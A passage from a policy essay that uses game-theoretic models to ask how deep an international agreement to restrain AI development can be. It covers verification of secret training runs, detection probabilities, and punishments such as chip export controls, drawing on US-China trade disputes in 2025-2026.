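The limits on cooperation in Barrett's models come from the payoffs of the pollution game. AI restraint shares some features of that game, since a state that holds back gives up income and military capability, while every state benefits from a lower risk of catastrophe. Other parts of the model are different for AI.

| | Cutting pollution | Holding back AI |
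|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | The country that cuts | The state that holds back |
| Who benefits | Every country | Every state, if the risk of catastrophe falls |
| What a defector gains | The cost it saves, minus the benefit it loses from its own cut | The same, plus a lead over its rivals |
| Effect of one outsider | The total cut is slightly smaller | The danger may return in full |
| What members can withhold from outsiders | Trade, but not clean air | Chips, cloud computing and technical knowledge |
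| What follows a breach | The same game again | A lasting lead for the violator, or the end of the race |

### How fear of catastrophe changes the game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, sets out a simple model of two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country either develops AGI at a careful pace or races by spending less on safety. Even the careful choice leads to AGI, so it involves much less restraint than a pause.

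The first country to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both race or both hold back, each is equally likely to be first. If only one races, the country that holds back comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either races, both lose *c*, the harm from risks such as losing control of the AI.

Racing against a rival that holds back raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and costs it *c*. When the gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 1/4, so that racing gains a country 2. With *c* at 1, the payoffs of countries 1 and 2 are:

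| | 2 holds back | 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **1 races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each country does better by racing whatever the other does. If both believe that a race is more dangerous, and *c* is 3, the payoffs become:

| | 2 holds back | 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **1 races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Now each country wants to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A treaty that moves both countries from racing to holding back would be deep but need no punishments, because neither country could gain by breaking it alone. Downs and colleagues' rule that deeper agreements need harsher punishments therefore doesn't apply.

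The countries still have to trust each other. With these numbers, a country does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is at least 2/*c*. That threshold is two-thirds when *c* is 3 and one-fifth when *c* is 10. When *c* is 1, holding back is the worse choice even if the country is certain its rival will hold back.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma, partly because they think racing makes a rival more likely to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that if a catastrophe would hurt every country equally, the harm cancels out of each country's decision, so even an enormous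 danger would not deter any of them.

Both positions are consistent with the RAND payoffs. A country that is certain its rival will race gets 6 − *c* by racing and 4 − *c* by holding back, so the size of *c* doesn't affect its choice. The size of *c* matters only if the country thinks its rival might hold back. A credible treaty could create that expectation, so I don't think the argument that *c* cancels out shows that a treaty would fail.

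The model also assumes that both governments see the same danger. If one believes *c* is 3 and the other believes it is 1, the second will race and the first will then race too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing. They cite opinion polls and a 2023 open letter for a six-month pause that attracted over 30,000 signatures, but these mostly show what researchers and the public think, rather than governments. Abraham and colleagues cite a July 2025 White House plan titled *Winning the Race*.

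### When retaliation is too dangerous

Greater fear can also weaken an agreement. In RAND's model, one racing country creates the whole danger, and a second adds nothing. Suppose instead that each country loses 1 from the catastrophe if one of them races and 4 if both do.

| | 2 holds back | 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **1 races** | 7, 3 | 2, 2 |

This is the game of chicken. Each country would like to race while the other holds back, but if its rival is already racing, it does better to hold back, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2. The threat to resume racing after a violation is therefore not credible. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but that follows from their assumption about the danger, which they list as one of the assumptions that future work could change.

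In Gan's model of a pause, a fairly small change in risk can change a country's best choice. In the main example, the probability of catastrophe is 20 percent if one country advances and 40 percent if both do. A country that discovers that the other has secretly advanced gets a payoff of 1.0 if it resumes development and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so it resumes. If the probability of catastrophe when both advance were above about 53 percent and everything else stayed the same, it would wait.

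The scenario that Gan's model draws on is even more dangerous, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a full race. At that level of risk, the leading country would at first rather let its rival advance than respond. Its threat to respond becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause has made a race less deadly.

Fear of catastrophe makes countries less tempted to cheat, but it can also make their threats to retaliate less believable. Deep agreements are easiest to sustain when one country racing creates most of the danger, because a second country that races in response adds little more.

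### When restraint pays by itself

If the loss from catastrophe is 3 when one country races and 6 when both do, each country does better by holding back whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues model a race that carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and find that both states can likewise pause without an agreement, if they consider the catastrophe bad enough compared with the benefits of winning. If they consider it less severe, the leader may pause while the country behind it races to catch up.

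The industrial countries were in much the same position under the Montreal Protocol. An AI limit of this kind could attract many members and set demanding requirements on paper, but it would change little, because the members would have held back anyway.

However, self-interest may do little to restrain developers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates how dangerous unsafe development must be before developers avoid it, assuming an accident destroys only the earnings of the developer that took the risk. A safe developer earns 59 against a safe rival and 5.4 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer that has no accident earns 121.6 against a safe rival and 68 against an unsafe one.

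If both developers are safe, neither gains by switching to unsafe development once the risk of an accident reaches about 52 percent, because its expected earnings would then fall below the 59 it earns by staying safe. Against an unsafe rival, safe development is the better choice only when the risk is above 92 percent. These thresholds are high because winning is worth a lot and a developer loses no more than its earnings in an accident. A government that feared for its country's survival would choose safe development at a lower risk.

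### When a lead gives power over others

A lead in AI might give a country power over its neighbours, which polluting does not. In RAND's model, a larger difference in payoff between coming first and second, *A* − *B*, increases the temptation to race but doesn't change *c*, the amount each country gains when both hold back instead of racing. If the difference rises from 8 to 16, a country gains 4 instead of 2 by racing against a rival that holds back. With *c* at 3, this turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

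Rivalry therefore favours shallower agreements. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that states pause more readily when the winner's advantage is smaller.

But this effect depends on how quickly each side can respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, while safety research moves at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster can end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster has a constant rate *λ*, and there are three cases:

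- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race and cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are stable.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, keeping to a safe pace is stable and constant racing is not.

When *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, a safe pace becomes possible once *λ* reaches 0.5. If *β* rises to 1.5, a *λ* of 0.25 is enough. Stronger rivalry makes cooperation easier here because each firm sees the other's progress and can respond at once. A firm that speeds up gains no lead and only starts a race in which the two firms reduce each other's profits.

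When firms can hide their progress for a time, a violator builds a lead before its rival responds, which makes a safe pace harder to sustain. Rivalry therefore limits how much restraint an agreement can sustain mainly when a violator can get ahead unnoticed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging the stability of AI agreements in a similar way, by how little defecting first would improve a party's chance of winning under each design.

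### When one outsider can undo everyone's restraint

Each cut in pollution helps a little, even if other countries do nothing. But if one uncontrolled AI system could cause a global catastrophe, restraint by four out of five capable states might achieve nothing. Economists call this a weakest-link problem.

The table compares the original five-country game with a version in which the benefit of 15 appears only if all five hold back. A country that holds back still gives up 4.

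| | Pollution | One racing state creates the whole danger |
|---|---|---|
| All five hold back | 11 each | 11 each |
| One stops: its payoff | 12 | 0 |
| One stops: payoff of the other four | 8 each | −4 each |

In the pollution game, a country gains 1 by leaving. In the weakest-link version, it loses 11, because once it leaves, no benefit remains to free-ride on. Leaving makes a country worse off however many countries take part, as long as each values safety more than what it gives up through restraint. The reason large treaties fail in Barrett's models then no longer applies.

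However, a narrow treaty achieves nothing here, whereas two members could still produce some benefit in the pollution game. One government that dismisses the danger, or that values a lead in AI at more than 11, can make everyone else's restraint worthless. The treaty therefore needs broad membership to succeed, and the least worried of the capable states determines how much restraint it can require.

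Real AI risks are less clear-cut. An outsider that is years behind does not immediately undo the members' restraint, which is why Scher and colleagues expect a pause by the United States and China to gain some time even if it isn't enforced elsewhere. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced developer creates danger, so a treaty could leave out other developers until they came close to the leader. Smaller accidents are more like pollution because each additional developer adds some risk.

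### When members can withhold chips and knowledge

A climate coalition can penalise non-members with tariffs, but an AI coalition has more to withhold from them. Scher and colleagues propose restricting exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members, and giving members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Such exclusive benefits make free riding less attractive, which helps a treaty set strict limits and still attract many members. They work best on states that depend on the coalition's technology. States that can make their own advanced chips have less to lose by staying out, and their restraint is among the most important.

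*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models an agreement that uses technical knowledge as a reward. In the model, one state is ahead of the other. Research sometimes produces a useful discovery and sometimes a failure that harms both states. Any discovery may be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage.

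Under the agreement, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the agreement, both return to racing permanently, as under the grim strategy.

In one of the draft's examples, the agreement works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to keep sharing. When the draft sets the harm from losing the race at 1 instead of 4, no gap allows an agreement, because the leader has less to fear from a race. Higher stakes can make this kind of agreement possible if the gap is right.

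Paying the laggard to stop can fail where sharing knowledge works. If the laggard stopped, the leader would pull further ahead and eventually have no reason to keep paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

Stafford and Trager compare their agreement with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 states could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. However, some studies find that civilian assistance made states more likely to seek weapons.

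As a model of AI restraint, this agreement is one-sided. It requires deep restraint from the laggard, which gives up the race, while the leader carries on towards transformative AI and only has to share what it knows. A government that sees coming second as a threat to its survival would be unlikely to accept the laggard's role.

### When a breach can end the game

The punishments in Barrett's repeated game work because there is always a next period, but a state that secretly builds a decisive AI system may never need the others' cooperation again.

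Abraham and colleagues include this possibility in a second version of their model, in which AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. The countries use the grim strategy. If we leave aside the smaller gains that they make along the way, holding back is stable when

*c* > *e*(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

where *e* is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. With the numbers from the prisoner's dilemma above, the condition becomes 1 > 2*e*, so cooperation survives if *e* is below one half. If the game were played only once, it would fail.

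Racing would probably make AGI arrive sooner, though the model assumes it doesn't. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the chance that the breach decides the race before the other side responds. If that chance were 80 percent, cheating would bring a payoff of 7 with probability 0.8 and 5 otherwise, an average of 6.6, compared with 6 for holding back. A single large breach can therefore be worth attempting even when a small one isn't.

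The same example shows why renegotiation matters. If a country cheats and AGI does not arrive, both countries can expect 5 from continuing to race and 6 from holding back again, so they would rather cancel the punishment. Penance would give the punisher a reason not to cancel, because it might get 7 by racing while the violator holds back. But the violator would get only 3 if AGI arrived during that round, and 6 if it arrived later. It prefers this to continued racing only if 6 − 3*e* ≥ 5, so *e* can be at most one third.

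In the two-country pollution game, penance worked at the same discount factor as the grim strategy. In the AI game, penance stops working at a lower risk of a sudden end to the game than the grim strategy does. While the punisher races, the danger exists whether or not the violator holds back, so the violator has less reason to hold back.

Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a state has less reason to care about its reputation if it expects a decisive and permanent advantage. They also stress that such an advantage may never be possible. In Gan's example, a follower that secretly advances throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after restarting. A breach like that would end the game only if a temporary lead were enough to gain lasting power.

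### What the AI models leave out

None of these AI models includes a test of whether its punishments would survive renegotiation. Abraham and colleagues rely on the grim strategy, as do Stafford and Trager, and Gan states that the pause model does not cover renegotiation. Fudenberg and Koh also use the grim strategy for some results, but another of their strategies works more like Getting-Even. A firm that has got ahead may pause until its rival catches up, after which both keep to a safe pace. This strategy depends only on how far each firm has advanced, so the firms have no separate punishment to cancel. It works only if the leader would rather wait than race on, and the leader may not if safety research is too far behind.

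All of these models also have just two players, so they cannot show how an agreement's depth changes as more states join. Abraham and colleagues leave that to future work.

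## How do impatience and missed violations limit depth?

Most of the calculations so far assume that the other members notice every violation within one period. In practice, they may notice a violation late or never. A simple condition from Harstad shows how much depth a treaty loses when violations can be missed and when governments care little about the future.

### Harstad's compliance condition

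Suppose a treaty has *m* members, and each makes an effort *x* beyond what it would do alone, so that *x* is the treaty's depth. A unit of effort is worth *c* to every other member, so each member gains *c*(*m* − 1)*x* from the efforts of the others. Its own effort costs it *bx*²/2, after subtracting the benefit to itself. A member that cheats saves this cost for one period, but then the treaty collapses and every country goes back to acting alone, which counts as 0. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

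(*c*(*m* − 1)*x* − *bx*²/2) / (1 − δ) ≥ *c*(*m* − 1)*x*

which simplifies to

*x* ≤ 2δ*c*(*m* − 1)/*b*

The best effort for the members as a group is *c*(*m* − 1)/*b*, because any further unit would cost more than it is worth to the others. The treaty can therefore sustain a fraction 2δ of this ideal depth, or all of it if 2δ exceeds 1.

In the earlier example with ten countries that choose how much to cut, *b* and *c* are both 1, and each country would ideally cut 9 units more than it would alone. If δ is at least 0.5, the treaty can sustain all 9 extra units. If δ is 0.3, it can sustain only 60 percent of them, or 5.4 units, because beyond that a country would save more by cheating than the lost cooperation is worth to it.

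The share is the same for any number of members. For large treaties, it is much less restrictive than the cap that applies when only a few chosen members punish. But it relies on the threat of permanent collapse, which is not credible if members can renegotiate.

### When a violation may go unnoticed

Harstad then supposes that the others notice and punish a violation only with probability *q*. A violator that escapes notice keeps receiving the benefit of their efforts. If the punishment is still permanent, the sustainable share of the ideal depth becomes

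2*q*δ / (1 − δ + *q*δ)

Harstad gives the condition but not the percentages below, which are calculations from it.

| Chance of catching a violation in each period (*q*) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 62% |
| 10% | 18% | 38% | 95% |
| 20% | 33% | 64% | 100% |
| 50% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If governments are patient, even poor detection can support a deep treaty. The treaty reaches full depth when *q* is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is the interest rate per period. At δ = 0.9, members need to catch about 11 percent of violations, but at δ = 0.5 they need to catch all of them.

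When a treaty is shallower than ideal, its members lose a smaller share of the benefits than of the depth, because the first units of effort cost the least. At 33 percent of the ideal depth, members still get 56 percent of the possible gain. This may not be true of AI, where partial restraint could leave most of the danger in place.

### When the punishment ends

If the members expect to renegotiate after *T* periods, the punishment lasts only that long. In the formula, this is equivalent to multiplying *q* by 1 − δ^*T*. With δ at 0.9 and *q* at 10 percent, the sustainable share falls as follows.

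| Length of the punishment | Share of the ideal depth |
|---|---|
| Permanent | 95% |
| 10 periods | 74% |
| 5 periods | 54% |
| 2 periods | 29% |
| 1 period | 17% |

Better detection can make up for much of this. With a five-period punishment, the treaty regains full depth if *q* rises from 10 to about 27 percent. Even a one-period punishment sustains 95 percent of the ideal depth if members catch every violation, which is as much as a permanent punishment sustains when they catch one in ten.

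If the members renegotiate at once, *T* and the depth are both 0. Harstad's condition takes *T* as given and does not explain why members would wait five periods, or even one, before ending a punishment that hurts them all.

### How long a period lasts for AI

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes good verification as "early", meaning that other states find a breach before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, and "reliable", meaning that they are very likely to find it. In Harstad's condition, reliability is *q*, and speed determines the length of a period. A government with a discount factor δ of 0.9 for one year has a δ of 0.81 for two years and 0.99 for one month. Faster detection therefore raises δ, and it also raises the chance of catching a breach within any given time.

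Suppose a government has a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and the punishment for a breach is a two-year suspension of the treaty. If the other governments are certain to detect a breach after one year, the treaty can sustain full depth. If they need two years, the treaty can sustain 90 percent of that depth, and if they need four, only 53 percent. The figures would be lower for a government that expects AI to shift the balance of power within a few years and so gives less weight to later years.

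### Finding a secret training run

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists computing power among the most promising things to verify. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which need a lot of electricity and cooling. Researchers count the chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. The claim rests on a test in which a program that picks out data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The main clue is cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as sites shrink.

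The last column of the table gives the calculated time for each site to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap that Scher and colleagues proposed. The calculation assumes that an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training uses 40 percent of that capacity.

| Chips at the site | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | 3 days |
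| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10 months |

A site of 1,000 chips could therefore break the cap in a month without looking unusual from above. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues would allow only 16 unmonitored chips, which would need about five years to reach the cap.

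A looser cap is much easier to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four draft agreements whose limits on a single training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A violator would need about 80 chips to exceed the lowest limit within a year and about 80,000 to exceed the highest. In Harstad's model, the chance of detecting a violation, *q*, is the same whatever the treaty requires, but under a compute cap *q* falls as the treaty gets deeper, because smaller and less visible sites can break it. If the discount factor δ is 0.7 and a stricter cap reduces *q* from 50 to 10 percent, the sustainable share of the ideal depth drops from 100 to 38 percent.

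These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, which might show up in electricity grid records. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that reactors like those on some aircraft carriers could supply that much power off the grid. A state could also hide a data centre under the sea, though Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider this less likely than hiding one underground or disguising it as another kind of industrial building.

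### Finding the chips themselves

Inspectors could also look for missing chips instead of suspicious buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

New chips are easier to follow than old ones. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, so the main difficulty would be finding chips that already existed when the treaty began.

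Smuggling under American export controls suggests that large numbers of chips can be hidden. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000, less than half of the central estimate. Governments may know about more of the smuggled chips, and a treaty would allow inspections that export controls do not. Still, if so much smuggling left no public trace, I would not assume that *q* is close to 1 for a state that prepares carefully.

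The AI Futures Project has estimated how much AI computing power a careful state could hide under Plan A, its proposed deal between the United States and China. According to a passage that a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*, if China began a year before the deal, it could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The project's central estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before adjusting for the chance of later discovery. The project says its members disagreed about this and remain very uncertain.

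A hidden project of that size could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about half an hour. But *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about the scenario, reports the scenario project's calculation that the hidden project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. If the other side had a 10 percent chance of finding it each year, it would have a 65 percent chance of finding it within ten years. A yearly chance of 20 percent would raise that to 89 percent. Weak detection is therefore more useful against a slow breach than a fast one.

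### Finding better algorithms

A lasting halt would need limits on research as well as on compute, and small experiments are much harder to detect than large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that about half of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable".

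However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and some important improvements show their full benefit only at scale. Researchers therefore need more chips to test whether an idea will improve the most capable models, which makes the researchers easier to find.

Inspectors could also watch people. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models. Whistleblowers could report secret work for a reward, as they report securities fraud under an American programme that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that informants could still expose a project spread over many small sites, since the project would probably need many accomplices.

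This advantage may not last. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. These systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers. A secret project that relied on them would also have fewer people who could inform on it.

Scher also informally guesses that a legal ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, mostly because people and companies obey the law. But such a ban would not restrain a government running its own secret project.

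### Buying depth with verification

These methods can support a deeper treaty together even if each is weak alone. Suppose satellites, chip records and whistleblowers each had an independent 20 percent chance of exposing a breach in a given period. Together they would have a 49 percent chance. With δ at 0.5 and permanent punishment, using all three instead of one would raise the sustainable share of the ideal depth from 33 to 66 percent. Two countries could therefore deepen an agreement between them by verifying it better, without adding members. Environmental models that assume every violation is visible leave out this option.

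The price of verification at declared data centres looks modest. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years, although they would first have to build and install special hardware. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, estimate that the hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Governments might object more to foreign inspectors in their most important laboratories than to this cost.

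Better verification can deepen a treaty only until it reaches its ideal depth. It also does little to attract outsiders, because free riders openly stay out. And it cannot deter a breach that is likely to end the game before anyone responds.

The chance of detection may also fall over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that the computing AI chips can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued for five years, a site of about 1 megawatt could do what a 10-megawatt site does now, and satellites would probably miss the smaller site. A treaty that slowed chip development would delay this, but better algorithms would still reduce the number of chips a violator needed.

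Looking harder for violations can also produce false alarms, which Harstad's condition leaves out. If there were a 5 percent chance of a false accusation each year and the punishment was permanent, a treaty that everybody obeyed would last only 20 years on average. Shorter punishments would reduce the damage from such mistakes, but they would also deter violations less.

Finally, *q* is the chance that the other members both notice a violation and punish it. Koopmanschap and Barten address detection but leave open how states would respond. Even if the other members have good satellites and see every violation, *q* is zero if they do nothing about it.

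## Which punishments for breaking an AI agreement would states carry out?

Catching violators deters violations only if the other members would rather punish a violator than forgive it. An AI agreement could use five main kinds of punishment, which the table ranks from most to least credible. No state has yet punished another for breaking an AI agreement, so the ranking is a judgement based on how much each punishment would harm those who impose it and how governments have used similar measures for other purposes.

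| Punishment | Who pays, besides the violator | Who gains | Can it match the breach? | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Resuming development until level with the violator | Everyone, if the danger grows | The punisher, which recovers lost ground | Yes | Partly, because knowledge remains |
| 2. Cutting off chips and cloud access | Chip sellers, data centres, and industries that suffer retaliation | The punisher, if it wants a larger lead | Yes | Yes, unless the violator has found other suppliers |
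| 3. Withholding shared benefits | The punisher, if the violator responds by racing | The punisher, which saves the cost of sharing | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Tariffs | Importers, and exporters that suffer retaliation | Protected industries and the treasury | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Sabotage or force | Possibly everyone, if the conflict escalates | A punisher that fears domination | Poorly | No |

### Resuming development

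The most obvious response to a breach is to resume the development that the agreement had stopped. But the violator may then offer to return to the agreement, and the other side has to decide whether to continue that development.

In RAND's model of two countries trying to build AGI, both would rather hold back again than continue a race set off by a breach. Resuming development therefore passes the renegotiation test only as penance, in which the violator keeps to the agreement for a time while the punisher races alone. If the harm from racing is 1, the punisher's payoff is 7 if it races alone and 6 if it forgives the violator, so it carries out the punishment.

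If the harm from racing is 3, the punisher gets only 5 by racing alone, so it would rather forgive and get 6. Its advantage over its rival no longer makes up for the danger that racing creates for both of them. Punishing stops being better than forgiving when the harm reaches 2.

This matters only when the governments disagree about the danger, because if both put the harm above 2, neither would want to cheat. Suppose one government puts the harm at 1 and its rival puts it at 3. The first gains by cheating. The rival would race for as long as the first did, but would forgive it as soon as it offered to stop. A government that fears AI more is therefore less able to deter others by threatening to build it.

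One solution is to let the punisher catch up with the violator but not overtake it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced developer creates danger, so catching up would add little danger. The response would also match the breach, so if the violator trained a model with ten times the permitted compute, the other side could train one with the same amount.

However, catching up only cancels the violator's lead. If some breaches go unnoticed, a state that loses nothing when caught still gains on average by cheating. To deter cheating, the punisher has to go further than the violator did, which brings back the danger.

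Resuming development is also hard to reverse. Governments could delete the new models, but their researchers would remember what they had learned, so the agreement would restart with both sides closer to dangerous AI.

### Why a great power would resist penance

A violator that does penance risks losing the race to AGI while its rival goes ahead. It would also have to trust the punisher to stop on time. Patell and Guest examine a similar promise that the United States could make, not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They give two reasons why rivals might not believe it. A penalty large enough to make a state keep its promise today may be trivial once AI has made that state far more powerful, and the state's leaders or their aims may change. Both reasons also apply to a punisher that pulls ahead during penance.

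Governments may retaliate instead of accepting punishment. Fortune (2025) reported that when the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China stopped exporting rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. A fine paid in money or chips would be less dangerous than letting the punishing state race to develop AI, but a government that refused to accept that punishment could also refuse to pay a fine.

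### Cutting off chips and cloud access

A chip embargo doesn't need the violator's cooperation. It also slows the violator down without speeding up anyone else, so even a government that is very afraid of AI could carry it out. But only the United States and its allies could use it against China, because they control the supply of the most advanced chips. China's closest equivalent would be withholding rare earths.

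American controls on chip sales to China are the best available test of this punishment, although the United States did not impose them for violating any AI agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), their purpose is to preserve the American lead and slow China's development of advanced chips and AI.

The controls show that a government can adjust this penalty by chip, buyer or country. Sellers also adapt their products to the controls. After the United States restricted Nvidia's best chips in 2022, the company designed slightly weaker ones for China, and when the government restricted those too, Nvidia designed the H20.

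In 2025, the Trump administration began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip and chip-design software to China. By then, American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 percent and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125 percent, according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025). In July, the administration dropped the licence requirement for the software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets.

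It also agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, according to The Sun (Malaysia). Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 control "a negotiating chip" a month after denying that the deal with China was a quid pro quo. In August, the government approved H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.

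The next exchange followed the same pattern. In September 2025, the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, and in October China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Each side then suspended its new measure for a year in exchange for the other side doing the same, according to the National Law Review. In November 2026, they extended both suspensions by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

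Meanwhile, the United States had relaxed its chip controls further. In January 2026, it began to consider licences to sell China the H200, Nvidia's second-best chip, after almost always refusing them before. The government would collect a 25 percent import tariff on the chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that China could buy computing power equal to nearly 900,000 H200s under the new policy.

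Then the government tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres abroad, which export controls on the chips did not prevent. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide companies based in China with more computing power than about 760 H100s (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That many H100s could reach the proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six weeks. Data centres that already provide that much computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence.

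### When a penalty can be traded away

In the pollution game, a violator could pay to avoid penance, and a large enough payment still deterred cheating. In 2025, by contrast, China won relief from the American controls mainly by easing restrictions it had imposed during the dispute. A violator that escapes punishment this way ends up no worse off than before the breach and keeps whatever it gained by cheating.

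In the two-country pollution game, the punisher gets 3 during penance and 2 if it forgives. If the game is changed so that the violator can retaliate, and this reduces the punisher's payoff by 2 for as long as the penance lasts, the punisher gets only 1 from punishing and would rather forgive. The threat of retaliation can therefore deter a punishment that would otherwise pass the renegotiation test.

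Governments may also hold back from punishing a breach to protect the wider relationship. The United States suspects Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China. If the same thing happened under an AI agreement, the other side would be less likely to punish a breach even after detecting it.

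A group of Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) warned that bargaining over the chips risked making the controls less credible. Their criticism is fair with regard to deterrence, but the administration kept its ban on Nvidia's best chips throughout, and it introduced the remote-access rule in the same week that the two presidents met and kept their trade truce. Restrictions that protect the American lead seem harder to bargain away than those the administration introduced shortly before or during negotiations.

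Congress could make the penalty harder to trade away. One bill would forbid licences for certain chips unless Congress approved them by joint resolution. That would make a quick pardon less likely, but the penalty would also be harder to lift once the violator complied again, and a violator that doesn't expect relief has little reason to return to the agreement.

An agreement could instead specify in advance when a penalty begins and ends. The suspended controls on affiliates and rare earths already work partly this way, since they return on a fixed date unless the governments act. However, both governments postponed that date in November 2026, so an automatic penalty still depends on their willingness to let it take effect.

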